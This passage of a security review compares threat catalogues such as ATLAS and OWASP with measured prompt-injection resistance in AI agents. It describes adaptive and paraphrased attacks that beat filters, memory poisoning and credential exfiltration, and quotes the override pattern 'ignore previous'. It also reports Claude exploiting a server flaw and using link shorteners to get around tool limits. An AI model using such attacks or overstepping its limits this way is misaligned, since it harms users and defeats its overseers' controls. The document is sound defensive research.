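Opus 5 was safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. Even with probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was later scored on, and a real attacker rarely gets 200 tries at a known target without someone noticing. These rates are therefore more useful as stress-test results than as forecasts of how often real attacks would succeed.

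Fable 5.1's results also show how software around a model can weaken it. Anthropic's classifiers can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when they detect a possible cybersecurity risk. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came through it, while none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. The safeguard against cybersecurity misuse had left the product more exposed to prompt injection. Anyone who tested only the model, or counted the classifier as one more control on a coverage map, would have missed this.

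Resistance also depends on the type of task. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. In a web browser, a different set of attacks worked 2.64% of the time with the safeguards off. None worked in any of the 110 scenarios with Anthropic's "auto mode", which adds the probes and a second check on risky actions.

The pattern was reversed for the older Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in Shan and colleagues' test. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface, the chance of a successful attack by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. All of these results would go under the same ATLAS entry.

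Other companies' results are hard to compare with these. In June, VentureBeat found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published different kinds of safety documents and used different injection tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model had low failure rates for attacks through the chat and higher rates for those through tools and outside content. A buyer who saw only the chat figure would overestimate how safe the model is as an agent.

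Even the September figures are slightly old. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same week, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic also measured its lowest browser rates inside its own product, with auto mode on, and someone who connects the same model to OpenClaw may not get those safeguards.

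## Does a control that stops a listed technique still work when the attack changes?

Suppose the developers of the mailbox agent install a filter, run a set of known prompt injections against it and see every one fail. They then record OWASP's prompt injection category as covered. To support that claim, they would need to know that the same attacks succeeded before they installed the filter, because the model may already have been refusing them. They would also need to try attacks that the filter's makers hadn't seen, including some from a person who keeps trying after the first failure, and check that the agent can still answer the mail.

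Researchers made all of these checks in 2025 and 2026, though rarely in the same study.

### Which control closed which category

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tried to find the control responsible for each gain. The test used four small programs that stand in for AI applications, each with different controls:

- no controls
- a refusal filter, which rejects any message that matches one of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous"
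- usage limits, which cap the length of replies, allow only one model and accept at most five requests a second from one address
- the filter and the usage limits together, plus a login for the list of tools and a scrubber that removes credentials from messages

A scanner then sent each program 17 probes, each tied to an OWASP category. The table counts findings, which are responses that showed a vulnerability, and one probe can produce several.

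| OWASP category | Probes | No controls | Filter only | Usage limits only | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (running up the owner's bill) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **40** | **25** | **6** | **0** |

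The filter removed every finding for prompt injection and system prompt leakage, but none in the other three categories. Most of the excessive agency probes were requests for the list of tools, so those findings disappeared only when viewing the list required a login. A team that saw only a single coverage figure for the fully defended program couldn't tell which findings each control removed, so it wouldn't know what it would lose if it had to drop one.

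Usage limits cut prompt injection findings from 12 to zero, even though they don't examine the content of messages. The scanner had sent its probes in quick succession from one address, so the rate limit rejected most of them regardless of what they contained. An attacker who sent one message and waited would have got through. A team with only usage limits would have appeared to cover four of the five categories, including prompt injection.

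Maiorano predicted that the limits would not affect prompt injection, and reports the result as a side effect. The limits also stopped the information disclosure probes by accident, because the probes need several requests in a row. If the team later raised the limits for its heaviest users, the leak would return and nobody would have reason to expect it.

### The same attacks in different words

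For a second test, Maiorano used a larger set of 60 attacks in the same five categories. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote five paraphrases of each, with instructions to keep the attack's purpose but avoid the original's trigger words. This time the requests went out slowly enough to stay under the rate limit, and the share of attacks that usage limits appeared to block fell from at least 98% to zero.

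The refusal filter lost much of what little effect it had:

| Category | Original attacks blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 20% (4 of 20) | 5% (5 of 100) |
| System prompt leakage | 25% (2 of 8) | 0% (0 of 40) |

These are drops of 15 and 25 percentage points. A filter that looks for certain words was almost bound to do badly against a paraphraser told to avoid them. With so few attacks, the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

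The first column is more worrying because the filter, which had removed every prompt injection finding in the 17-probe test, blocked only a fifth of a wider selection even before anyone reworded the attacks. Its eight patterns and the six original injection probes used several of the same well-known tricks, so the first test mostly checked the filter against attacks it was written to catch. Maiorano says a team that reports OWASP coverage on this basis has "wording-coverage, not behaviour-coverage".

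The paper also concludes that usage limits resist paraphrasing. This follows from how they work, since a cap on spending is the same whatever the request says. But the experiment adds no support for the conclusion, because the limits blocked none of the original or paraphrased requests.

All four programs were stubs that contained no language model and mostly echoed what they received. The counts therefore measure whether a control stopped a message, but not whether a real model would have obeyed it. Maiorano also ran the paraphrase test on a fifth target, with a live Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter, and the block rates were identical. Gemini may still have refused some messages itself, because the test counted a refusal only if it contained the filter's stock phrase, "cannot help with that", and would have missed one worded differently.

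### Why a sample can't stand for the category

The ATLAS entry for prompt injection covers every text that could make a model follow an attacker's instructions. A filter is built from a limited number of examples or patterns and tested on a limited number of texts, perhaps 60 or 600. Testing a sample is normally a sensible way to learn about a larger group. A factory can test 60 light bulbs and estimate how many of the rest will fail, because they all come off the same production line.

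Attackers can keep rewording an attack until one version gets past the filter, then send that version to every agent with the same filter. Even a filter that stops 99% of possible wordings may therefore do little to protect those agents.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers often use known attacks to design or train their defences, then test them on similar attacks. In the researchers' experience, defences with reported attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

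### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, but these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Two of the defences change the prompt, either by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks got past them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks did so more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition in which over 500 participants together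 succeeded in every scenario, whereas the fixed attacks had succeeded in none.

These attackers had large computing resources and could see the score a filter gave each attempt, advantages that most criminals would lack. Some of the 12 defences also address a different problem, which is stopping users from getting harmful material out of a model. The rates therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but they are poor estimates of how often an ordinary attacker would. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

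Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave the attacker much less. It had six rounds to improve each injection, didn't know which defence it faced and learned only how often an attempt had succeeded. They tested ten defences on five models. The table shows attack success rates for four of the defences on GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model:

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
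|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions, with a model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A buyer who saw only the fixed-attack column would pick PIGuard, even though it does worse than ProtectAI and DRIFT once the attacker adapts. PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text needed for those tasks.

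The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed. Even a filter that did nothing would seem almost perfect on that model. A vendor can therefore get an excellent result by testing its product on a model that already resists the attack, so buyers should also ask for the attack's success rate without the product.

The success rate of attacks also depended heavily on the user's request. PIGuard let through 17% of adaptive attacks when the user spelled out the whole task, such as changing an address to one given in the message. It let through 54% when the user told the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list at a web address. The second request requires the agent to follow instructions in what it reads, so an injection can look like another item on the list. People use agents largely to avoid spelling everything out, so a test with precise requests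 probably underestimates the risk.

Newer models resist indirect prompt injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition from which OpenClaw's threat model takes its success rates of 0.5% and 8.5%. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and about 3% worked. Every model was vulnerable at least some of the time. The organisers chose to publish 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen but failed against every closed model. A vendor of a closed model could therefore score 100% on that set without any protection against the attacks that do work on its model.

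Models that resist known attacks can still fail against a more capable attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused from the Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A more capable automated attacker, however, could reliably make models follow injected instructions, including models that had seemed robust. Every model the Google DeepMind team tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. An attack success rate measured this year may therefore be too low for next year's attackers, even if nobody changes the agent.

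Their attacker only had to make the model take a harmless action that the user hadn't requested, such as logging someone's vital signs during a task about booking a tutor. A model might follow an instruction like that and still refuse to send out a password, so the results don't directly measure how much damage an attacker could do. They also switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the tests show how well the models resist attacks by themselves.

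### Two mappings with stated limits

Two other 2026 papers map their attacks to catalogues and are careful about what the mapping means.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent at work, some with attacks and some without. For each session they kept application records, which contain the conversation and the available tools, and kernel records, which list the requests the agent's programs made to the operating system, such as to open a file or contact another computer.

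King and colleagues compared their attacks with 25 OWASP categories, ten from the list for language models and fifteen from the guide to threats against agents. The abstract gives a total of 14 categories, made up of 11 that the attacks represent and three that they partly cover, according to an appendix. One type of attack is enough for a category to count, and King and colleagues describe this as "a claim about presence rather than exhaustive coverage".

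They trained or prompted ten detectors to tell attacks from harmless sessions. The scores below give the average chance that a detector rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| Attack | OWASP category | Application records | Kernel records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading credentials directly | Sensitive information disclosure | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
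| Copying secrets into a log | Sensitive information disclosure | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Redirecting data over the network | Sensitive information disclosure | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Planting instructions in retrieved documents | Prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | Prompt injection | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

A team that monitored only the agent's conversations would detect direct theft of credentials fairly well, but would do little better than chance when the agent copied them into a log. Both attacks belong to the same OWASP category. If the team tested only the first attack and marked the category as covered, it would not learn that its monitoring was weak against the second.

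The detectors had seen examples of all these attacks in training. King and colleagues also trained detectors without one whole family of attacks, then tested them on that family. The best detector still averaged 0.92, which is good evidence that it had learned more than a list of known attacks. The default rules of Falco, a widely used security monitor, averaged 0.57. But none of the attackers were trying to evade the detectors, and three kinds of attack, including messages hidden in blank spaces, leave no trace in either set of records.

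A detector could also fail when the agent changed. One detector scored only 0.66 on sessions from another agent, mainly because it relied on a count of temporary files that the original agent always created.

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that alter an agent's stored memory, instructions or configuration. They mapped these attacks to the ATLAS entries for context poisoning and configuration changes, which OpenClaw's maintainers left unused. They divided the attacks into 23 types by what the attacker changes, how, and by how much. The mappings show that the types correspond to recognised threats but "are not themselves empirical attack observations". Their results come from 55 attacks they ran, and they don't count a type as tested merely because it is in their catalogue.

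Chen and colleagues tried to protect an agent's memory file against six ways of altering it. Their tests used a lightweight program modelled on OpenClaw and assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent. Making the file read-only stopped the agent from editing it but not from deleting it, replacing it with another file, or removing the read-only setting. A team could honestly list this control as a defence against memory poisoning, but it blocked only three of the six ways. Three stronger barriers built into Linux blocked all six, but they also blocked legitimate updates to the memory, which would make the agent much less useful.

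Detection involved a similar trade-off:

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STIDE (unusual sequences of system requests) | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| AIDE (changed files) | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco (rules for changes to the agent's files) | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| Decision tree (size and timing of writes) | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

STIDE detected every attack by flagging nearly everything. The decision tree raised few false alarms but could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. Backups worked better in a separate test, where copies stored out of the agent's reach restored the files after all eight attacks. However, restoring a backup also discards any legitimate changes made since it was taken.

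### Controls that don't depend on the wording

Supporters of permission controls reply that most of this evidence is about filters, whereas a rule about what an agent may do doesn't depend on how an attacker phrases the request. If the rule holds, a team doesn't need to test every wording to claim that it stops a whole class of attacks.

Databases provide a good precedent. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and programs ran them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's text, so that the database treats the text only as data. Better detection of suspicious input had not solved the problem, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Language models have no equivalent separation between commands and data, so the corresponding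 controls for agents have to sit outside the model and check what it tries to do.

The best evidence for these controls comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested four of them among ten defences. Progent checks each tool call against a set of permissions. CaMeL and ROPE track where data came from and restrict what untrusted data can influence. DRIFT limits the agent to a plan based on the user's request. On GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent and 52.4% with no defence. For Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate stayed at or below 11% even when the user's request was vague, which is where the filters did worst. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. The results call for some caution because members of the team helped create ROPE and DRIFT, but they also helped create PIGuard and reported its poor results.

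Part of this protection comes from preventing the agent from doing its job. When a request was vague, Progent and DRIFT often allowed only tools that read information. An agent restricted in this way can't be tricked into making a payment, but it also can't pay the bills on its owner's to-do list. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70% to 46%, and CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points, which many owners would probably accept.

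Narisetty and colleagues separately tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The lower rate suggests that the adaptive attack, a single handwritten template, was weak, because an adaptive attacker can always fall back on the fixed attack. The team calls the result one small data point and warns that researchers have tested most controls of this kind mainly on fixed attacks, the same method that made filters look strong.

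A third test examined leaks of secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine combinations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user received it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Leaks are an easier problem than most because a program can search a reply for a secret it has on file, but such a search cannot detect that a payment is going to the wrong person.

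These tests are fairly strong evidence that limits on actions and data withstand rewording better than filters do. But the limits depend on good rules. Ma and colleagues say that CaMeL and ROPE are immune to rewording only if someone has specified their policies correctly, and OpenClaw's default of allowing web requests to any external address shows how permissive a working policy can be. Narisetty and colleagues add that most of these systems trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text gives it the user's authority. An attacker can also do harm without breaking the rules. For example, if the mailbox agent may reply to an approved supplier, an injected email could make it accept the supplier's worst offer.

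## What do catalogues miss, and does starting from the system's design catch it?

Every test described so far started from an attack somebody had already thought of. But a threat to the mailbox agent may be missing from the catalogue because the editors haven't added it yet, because nobody has shown that it works, or because it doesn't need an attacker. Developers can look for such threats by starting from their own system and asking what the agent could do, with or without an attacker.

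### How far ATLAS lags behind

ATLAS gained many of its entries on attacks against AI agents in September 2025, when version 5.0.0 was released. That version had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and MITRE lists 15 of these 112 as new. MITRE developed 14 of the 15 with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and already kept an open list of attacks on agents. The 14 include planting false memories in an agent, changing its configuration files, finding out which events trigger it, and sending data out through a tool that can write emails or update customer records.

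OWASP had published its guide to fifteen agent threats seven months earlier. A team that checked every ATLAS entry in August 2025 would have found none specifically for poisoning an agent's memory or changing its configuration.

The catalogue then grew quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, counts 84 techniques as of November 2025, and AICSR's capture of MITRE's data file has 101 as of May 2026. EC-Council, which trains security staff, reports 35 mitigations, and its other totals match the May release.

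| ATLAS contents | September 2025 | May 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 66 | 101 | 53% |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 112 | about 170 | about 52% |
| Mitigations | 26 | 35 | 35% |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 | 73% |

Most of this growth probably comes from MITRE adding attacks that were already possible. The growth makes coverage figures hard to compare over time. A team that had assigned a control to 60 of the 66 techniques in September would have had 91% coverage. If the team changed nothing and MITRE removed none of the old entries, its coverage would have fallen to 59% by May.

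People who use the catalogue also take time to adopt new entries. OpenClaw's maintainers published a threat model without the entries for context poisoning and configuration changes, which were about five months old by then. MITRE added seven other techniques only after investigating the OpenClaw incidents, so no team could have looked them up beforehand.

### Attacks that nobody has shown to work

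Even ATLAS's lowest maturity label, "feasible", requires somebody to have made the technique work, at least in a laboratory. This is a reasonable way to keep speculation out of a catalogue, but it doesn't help the first victim of a technique that nobody had demonstrated before the attack.

Published cases are also a small sample of what attackers do. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 prompt injections. ATLAS had only 57 case studies in May, covering every kind of attack on AI. Most of the 12,000 would presumably fit under techniques already in the catalogue, but a defender can't tell from a few dozen case studies which variations are common.

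A bigger catalogue may not solve this. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates existing catalogues on seven dimensions and proposes its own, with 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. It leaves out procedures, the specific instructions and tools that attackers use, because these are too numerous and change too fast. This is sensible, but the new catalogue therefore also omits the detail that often determines whether a filter works.

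Their ratings also need some caution. They give ATLAS an unqualified "Yes" on only one of seven dimensions, AI security, and give Cisco's framework one on all seven. They rate ATLAS "No" for systems with several agents or tools, three months after MITRE and Zenity had added entries on how attackers misuse an agent's tools. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite verdict, naming attacks that exploit trust between agents as one of ATLAS's strongest areas. Reviewers evidently disagree about how closely an entry has to match a threat to count as covering it.

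Damianakis and Psounis try to depend less on past attacks by starting from how a language model works. They describe six decisions that a model makes before it acts on an instruction. An attacker can interfere with each one by changing a different part of the text:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how easily a person or filter can read it
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation or role it describes
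- the form of response it asks for

A tester can go through these six classes and invent an attack on each, including some that nobody has tried. When Damianakis and Psounis sorted thousands of recorded attacks into the classes, they found that widely used agent benchmarks tested only part of the range. Attackers in one public competition, LLMail-Inject, favoured methods that those benchmarks undersampled, so a developer who had relied on the benchmarks would have been least prepared for them. The two researchers treat the completeness of their six classes as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove.

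They also argue that instructions planted in an agent's memory, in a tool's description or in a message from another agent are familiar injections that arrive by a new channel. If they are right, delays in the catalogue harm defenders less than the growth figures suggest, because often only the channel is new. But developers design many of their controls for particular channels, so a team that has never considered memory as a channel for attacks will probably leave it unguarded, even against an old technique.

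### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's model, Claude, during testing and everyday work. In different cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, though some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

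A tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's goal, so these cases have no natural place there. Some could still fit ATT&CK's entries for exploiting a flaw in a server, and the server's owner could reasonably use one, since from the owner's side the event looks much like any other break-in. The entry is less useful to the people running the agent. They can't fix someone else's server, and a guardrail that detects malicious instructions won't help if nobody has sent any.

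Permissions would have made more difference. An agent that can't reach live websites can't submit a form on one, whatever its reasons for trying.

OWASP's lists suit these cases better because a risk can exist without an attacker. The label "excessive agency" fits an agent that submits the wrong form, whether a stranger's email or the model's own mistake caused the error. Chang and colleagues also include 25 categories of harmful content, some of which a model might produce for an ordinary user. They rate both ATLAS and OWASP "No" on harmful content.

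ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' techniques, so it is reasonable for it to leave out harm that no attacker causes. The omission matters only if a team uses the catalogue as its whole threat model. More case studies wouldn't necessarily fix it. For example, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some of the details, partly at the organisations' request, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was a reasonable precaution, but it leaves other developers with less to learn from.

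### How the catalogues' makers have responded

MITRE has dealt with much of the complaint about delay. It published 18 updates to ATLAS between June 2021 and October 2025, about one every three months, with none listed between March and October 2024. It now updates ATLAS monthly. Cunningham and Dotter also describe a new process that lets outsiders propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. Sixteen organisations contributed to the latest phase of the work, including Microsoft, several banks and several security vendors, and some of them probably see new attacks before anyone has written about them.

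The same project produced ATLAS's first rapid-response report, meant to guide defenders soon after an incident. MITRE had already shown with its OpenClaw investigation that it could publish within days of an attack.

Maturity labels partly address the objection about documented attacks. ATLAS also includes techniques that have worked only in research, and a new filter lets a team pick them out. A team planning for next year might well start with those, though it still won't find attacks that researchers haven't tried.

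Teams that consult only ATT&CK will now come across AI, because MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to v20 in October, along with a case study of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The total number of Enterprise techniques rose only from 222 in the April release to 227, and the number of Enterprise mitigations stayed at 44. Some existing mitigations, such as limiting what an account may do, also apply to agents, so this isn't necessarily a gap. But a developer who looks up a new AI technique will mostly find advice written for ordinary software.

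NIST's draft taxonomy, by Hamin and four colleagues, is a slower response, open for comment until 18 December 2026. The final version is meant to give other standards a common language. The draft also describes ways to manage the consequences of attacks, which is useful when nobody can reliably prevent them.

None of these changes does much about harm that happens without an attacker. The monthly releases add more attack techniques, and NIST's draft is also a classification of attacks. A team needs a different starting point to deal with an agent that oversteps on its own.

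### Starting from the system

That alternative is to write down what the system has to protect, how data moves through it, and what each part is allowed to do. The mailbox agent's assets include the messages and the bank statements. Data flows from a stranger's email to the model, and from the model to the outgoing mail. The agent can read every folder and send mail to any address. Someone who had never heard of prompt injection could see from this description that a stranger's text reaches a program that can send private files anywhere.

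STRIDE is an established way to make such a review systematic. Its name stands for the six types of threat in the table below (Grofsky, 2025). Developers take each part of their diagram and ask whether each type of threat could occur there.

| Type of threat | A question about the mailbox agent |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can a stranger's email appear to come from the owner? |
| Tampering | Can text in an email change the agent's stored instructions? |
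| Repudiation | If the agent sends out a bank statement, can anyone establish later what led it to do so? |
| Information disclosure | Can the agent attach a private file to a reply? |
| Denial of service | Can a flood of messages stop the agent or run up the owner's bill? |
| Elevation of privilege | Can a stranger get the agent to do something only the owner may request? |

Developers can answer these questions without knowing of any previous attack. Some of the answers also apply to accidents. An agent that can attach private files to replies may attach one because a stranger tricked it or because it picked the wrong file. A confirmation step could help in both cases.

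STRIDE's questions are the same for a mail server as for an agent, so developers have to work out themselves where a language model changes the answer. MAESTRO, a newer method designed for agents, divides the system into seven layers: the model, its data, the agent framework, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of agents and extensions.

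The Cloud Security Alliance published a MAESTRO threat model of OpenClaw by Ken Huang in February 2026, the same month that OpenClaw's maintainers published theirs. Its first six layers contain 34 threats, most with a severity rating and the name of the relevant source file. A developer can open that file and look for the problem, whereas an ATLAS technique number doesn't show where in the code to look.

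Several of Huang's threats need no attacker, or are weaknesses in how people check the agent:

- If an owner sets one option wrongly, people who message the same agent can share a session, and the agent may reveal one person's conversation to another.
- OpenClaw has no system for noticing unusual behaviour while the agent runs.
- Nobody regularly tests the agent by attacking it, so a new feature or model could introduce a weakness that goes unnoticed.
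- A security audit that fails to reach the gateway may give no warning, leaving the owner with false confidence.

A team going through attackers' techniques could easily overlook all four. Huang also included poisoned memory, which the maintainers' list of 22 threats lacked even though ATLAS had an entry for it.

The MAESTRO model also has weaknesses. Many of its mitigations are warnings from OpenClaw's audit tool, which help only if the owner runs the audit and acts on the result. Huang also mixes existing protections with ones that developers should build. For example, the entry on credentials stored in plain text recommends the operating system's secure storage, but it also mentions that pairing codes expire after an hour, which doesn't protect an account token already on the disk. The analysis is based on the code and reports no attacks, so readers can't tell how well any of the protections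 work.

A review that starts from a diagram also misses what the diagram leaves out. OpenClaw's maintainers overlooked the tool through which a fooled model could change its own settings. Their diagram showed a general flow from the agent to its tools but no separate flow to the settings, so they had no obvious cue to ask whether the model could rewrite its own restrictions. Starting from the design would have caught this only if someone had listed what each tool could change.

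### Designs that limit what a fooled agent can do

Once a team knows the flows and permissions, it can remove the dangerous combinations. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is the simplest version. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

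If a task needs all three, a person should supervise it. The mailbox agent has all three. Its developers could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, keep it away from the bank statements, or let it only write drafts, which the owner sends. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, but the developers can apply it without predicting what an attacker might write.

The rule is a good check on a design, but an agent that passes it can still do damage. An agent that reads nothing untrusted satisfies the rule even if it can access and delete its owner's files, and it could still delete the wrong folder. The rule deals mainly with prompt injection, so it doesn't address much of the problem in Anthropic's report.

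*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) gives more detailed designs. Its main principle is that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger an action with consequences. In one pattern, the agent fixes its list of steps before it reads anything untrusted, so an email it reads later can't add one. A stricter pattern lets the model choose from a fixed set of actions but never shows it the results. The agent could open the owner's calendar on request, but it couldn't answer a question about what was in it.

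CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to keep more of the agent's usefulness by tracking where each piece of information came from. Suppose the owner asks the agent to send the latest invoice to the address in Anna's email. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. One model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program: find Anna's email, extract the address, fetch the invoice, send it.
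2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. The software running the program records that the address came from Anna's email.
4. Before sending the invoice, the software checks whether its policy allows that document to go to an address from that source.

A malicious line in the email can't add a command to delete files, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. The line could still make the second model return the attacker's address. The policy has to catch that, so the defence depends on how well the policy is written.

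CaMeL gave the best protection in the tests by Ma and colleagues, but agents using it completed far fewer tasks. One possible reason is that some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. In the invoice example, if the owner had said "do whatever Anna asks", the first model couldn't have written a complete program without reading Anna's email. The Rule of Two and the design patterns are general advice, and their effect on security and usefulness depends on how a team applies them, so each team would have to measure both in its own product.

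These designs can protect against injections that no catalogue contains, but Damianakis and Psounis point out that even the strongest guarantees of this kind cover only attacks on the agent's sequence of actions and on where its data goes. The underlying model still confuses instructions with data. If Anna's email led the second model to report a false total for an invoice, CaMeL could carry out every step as planned and still give the owner the wrong figure.

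Developers also need to check that the model can't get around a restriction. Claude's use of link shorteners shows that a model can do this even when no attacker is involved. OpenClaw's maintainers have proposed an allowlist of web addresses, which would need to check where a link finally leads as well as the address the model submits. Otherwise, the model could reach any other site through an approved link shortener.

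### How much do the two approaches overlap?

If nearly every threat from a design review already had an entry in a catalogue, a team might reasonably skip the review. Results from AegisShield, a tool Grofsky built for organisations without security specialists, seem relevant here. The tool uses generative AI to write STRIDE threats for a system and match them to ATT&CK techniques. Grofsky assessed over 8,000 generated threats, together with 243 threats from 15 published case studies, and reports that the tool mapped 85.4% of threats to ATT&CK.

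This suggests a large overlap, at least for the kinds of system in those case studies. About one threat in seven had no match. Some of those may have been poor threats, and others real problems that ATT&CK doesn't cover. For example, a customer falsely denying that they placed an order is a repudiation threat, but it doesn't obviously fit a catalogue of ways to break into computers.

The mapping rate doesn't measure whether the threats were right. Suppose the tool warns that an attacker could guess the password to a system's administration page. That warning matches a well-known ATT&CK technique, and it would still match if the system had no administration page. The match depends on the wording of the threat and the contents of the catalogue, so someone has to look at the system to find out whether the threat is real.

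A high rate is also easy to get because most descriptions of an attack will resemble at least one of ATT&CK's hundreds of techniques and sub-techniques. In addition, AegisShield prompts an OpenAI model both to write the threats and to map them. If the model learned about ATT&CK from its training data, it may well write threats in ATT&CK's terms, which would make them easier to match than threats that people came up with independently.

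The figure also describes the overlap in only one direction. The thousands of mapped threats could in principle all belong to 20 common techniques, with none matching the rest of the catalogue. A team would need to know the share of relevant ATT&CK techniques that the STRIDE review identified to see what it would lose by ignoring the catalogue.

Grofsky also tests the quality of the threats by measuring how close their meaning is to that of threats experts wrote for the same case studies. AegisShield's threats were similar enough to pass a statistical test. This is better evidence than the mapping rate, because the experts had considered particular systems. But a tool could score well by repeating the experts' more obvious points, and a correct threat that the experts had missed would count against it.

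### What each starting point finds

A catalogue is most useful for things that happen outside the developers' diagram. The poisoned OpenClaw skill, for instance, looked popular because of flaws in the marketplace. A diagram of code travelling from the marketplace to the agent doesn't show why an owner would trust that code, but someone who had read about earlier supply chain attacks would be more likely to ask. Attackers' preparations, such as training a copy of a model to practise on, are also easy to miss when the diagram includes only the defender's system.

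A design review is better at finding permissions that nobody needs, missing records, and settings that cause harm when an owner gets them wrong. It can also lead to a restriction that blocks an attack nobody has invented yet. Its results depend on how completely the team describes the system, and developers tend to leave out the parts they take for granted.

Drawing the diagram first and then going through the catalogue at each boundary makes sense, because a technique is easier to judge when the team knows what it would reach. But there is little evidence that this finds more threats. In the small study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, a method linked to ATLAS and OWASP covered no more of OWASP's categories than one with no outside catalogue. Both methods missed excessive agency, which a list of the system's permissions should have revealed.

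## How can a team connect catalogue entries to measured resistance?

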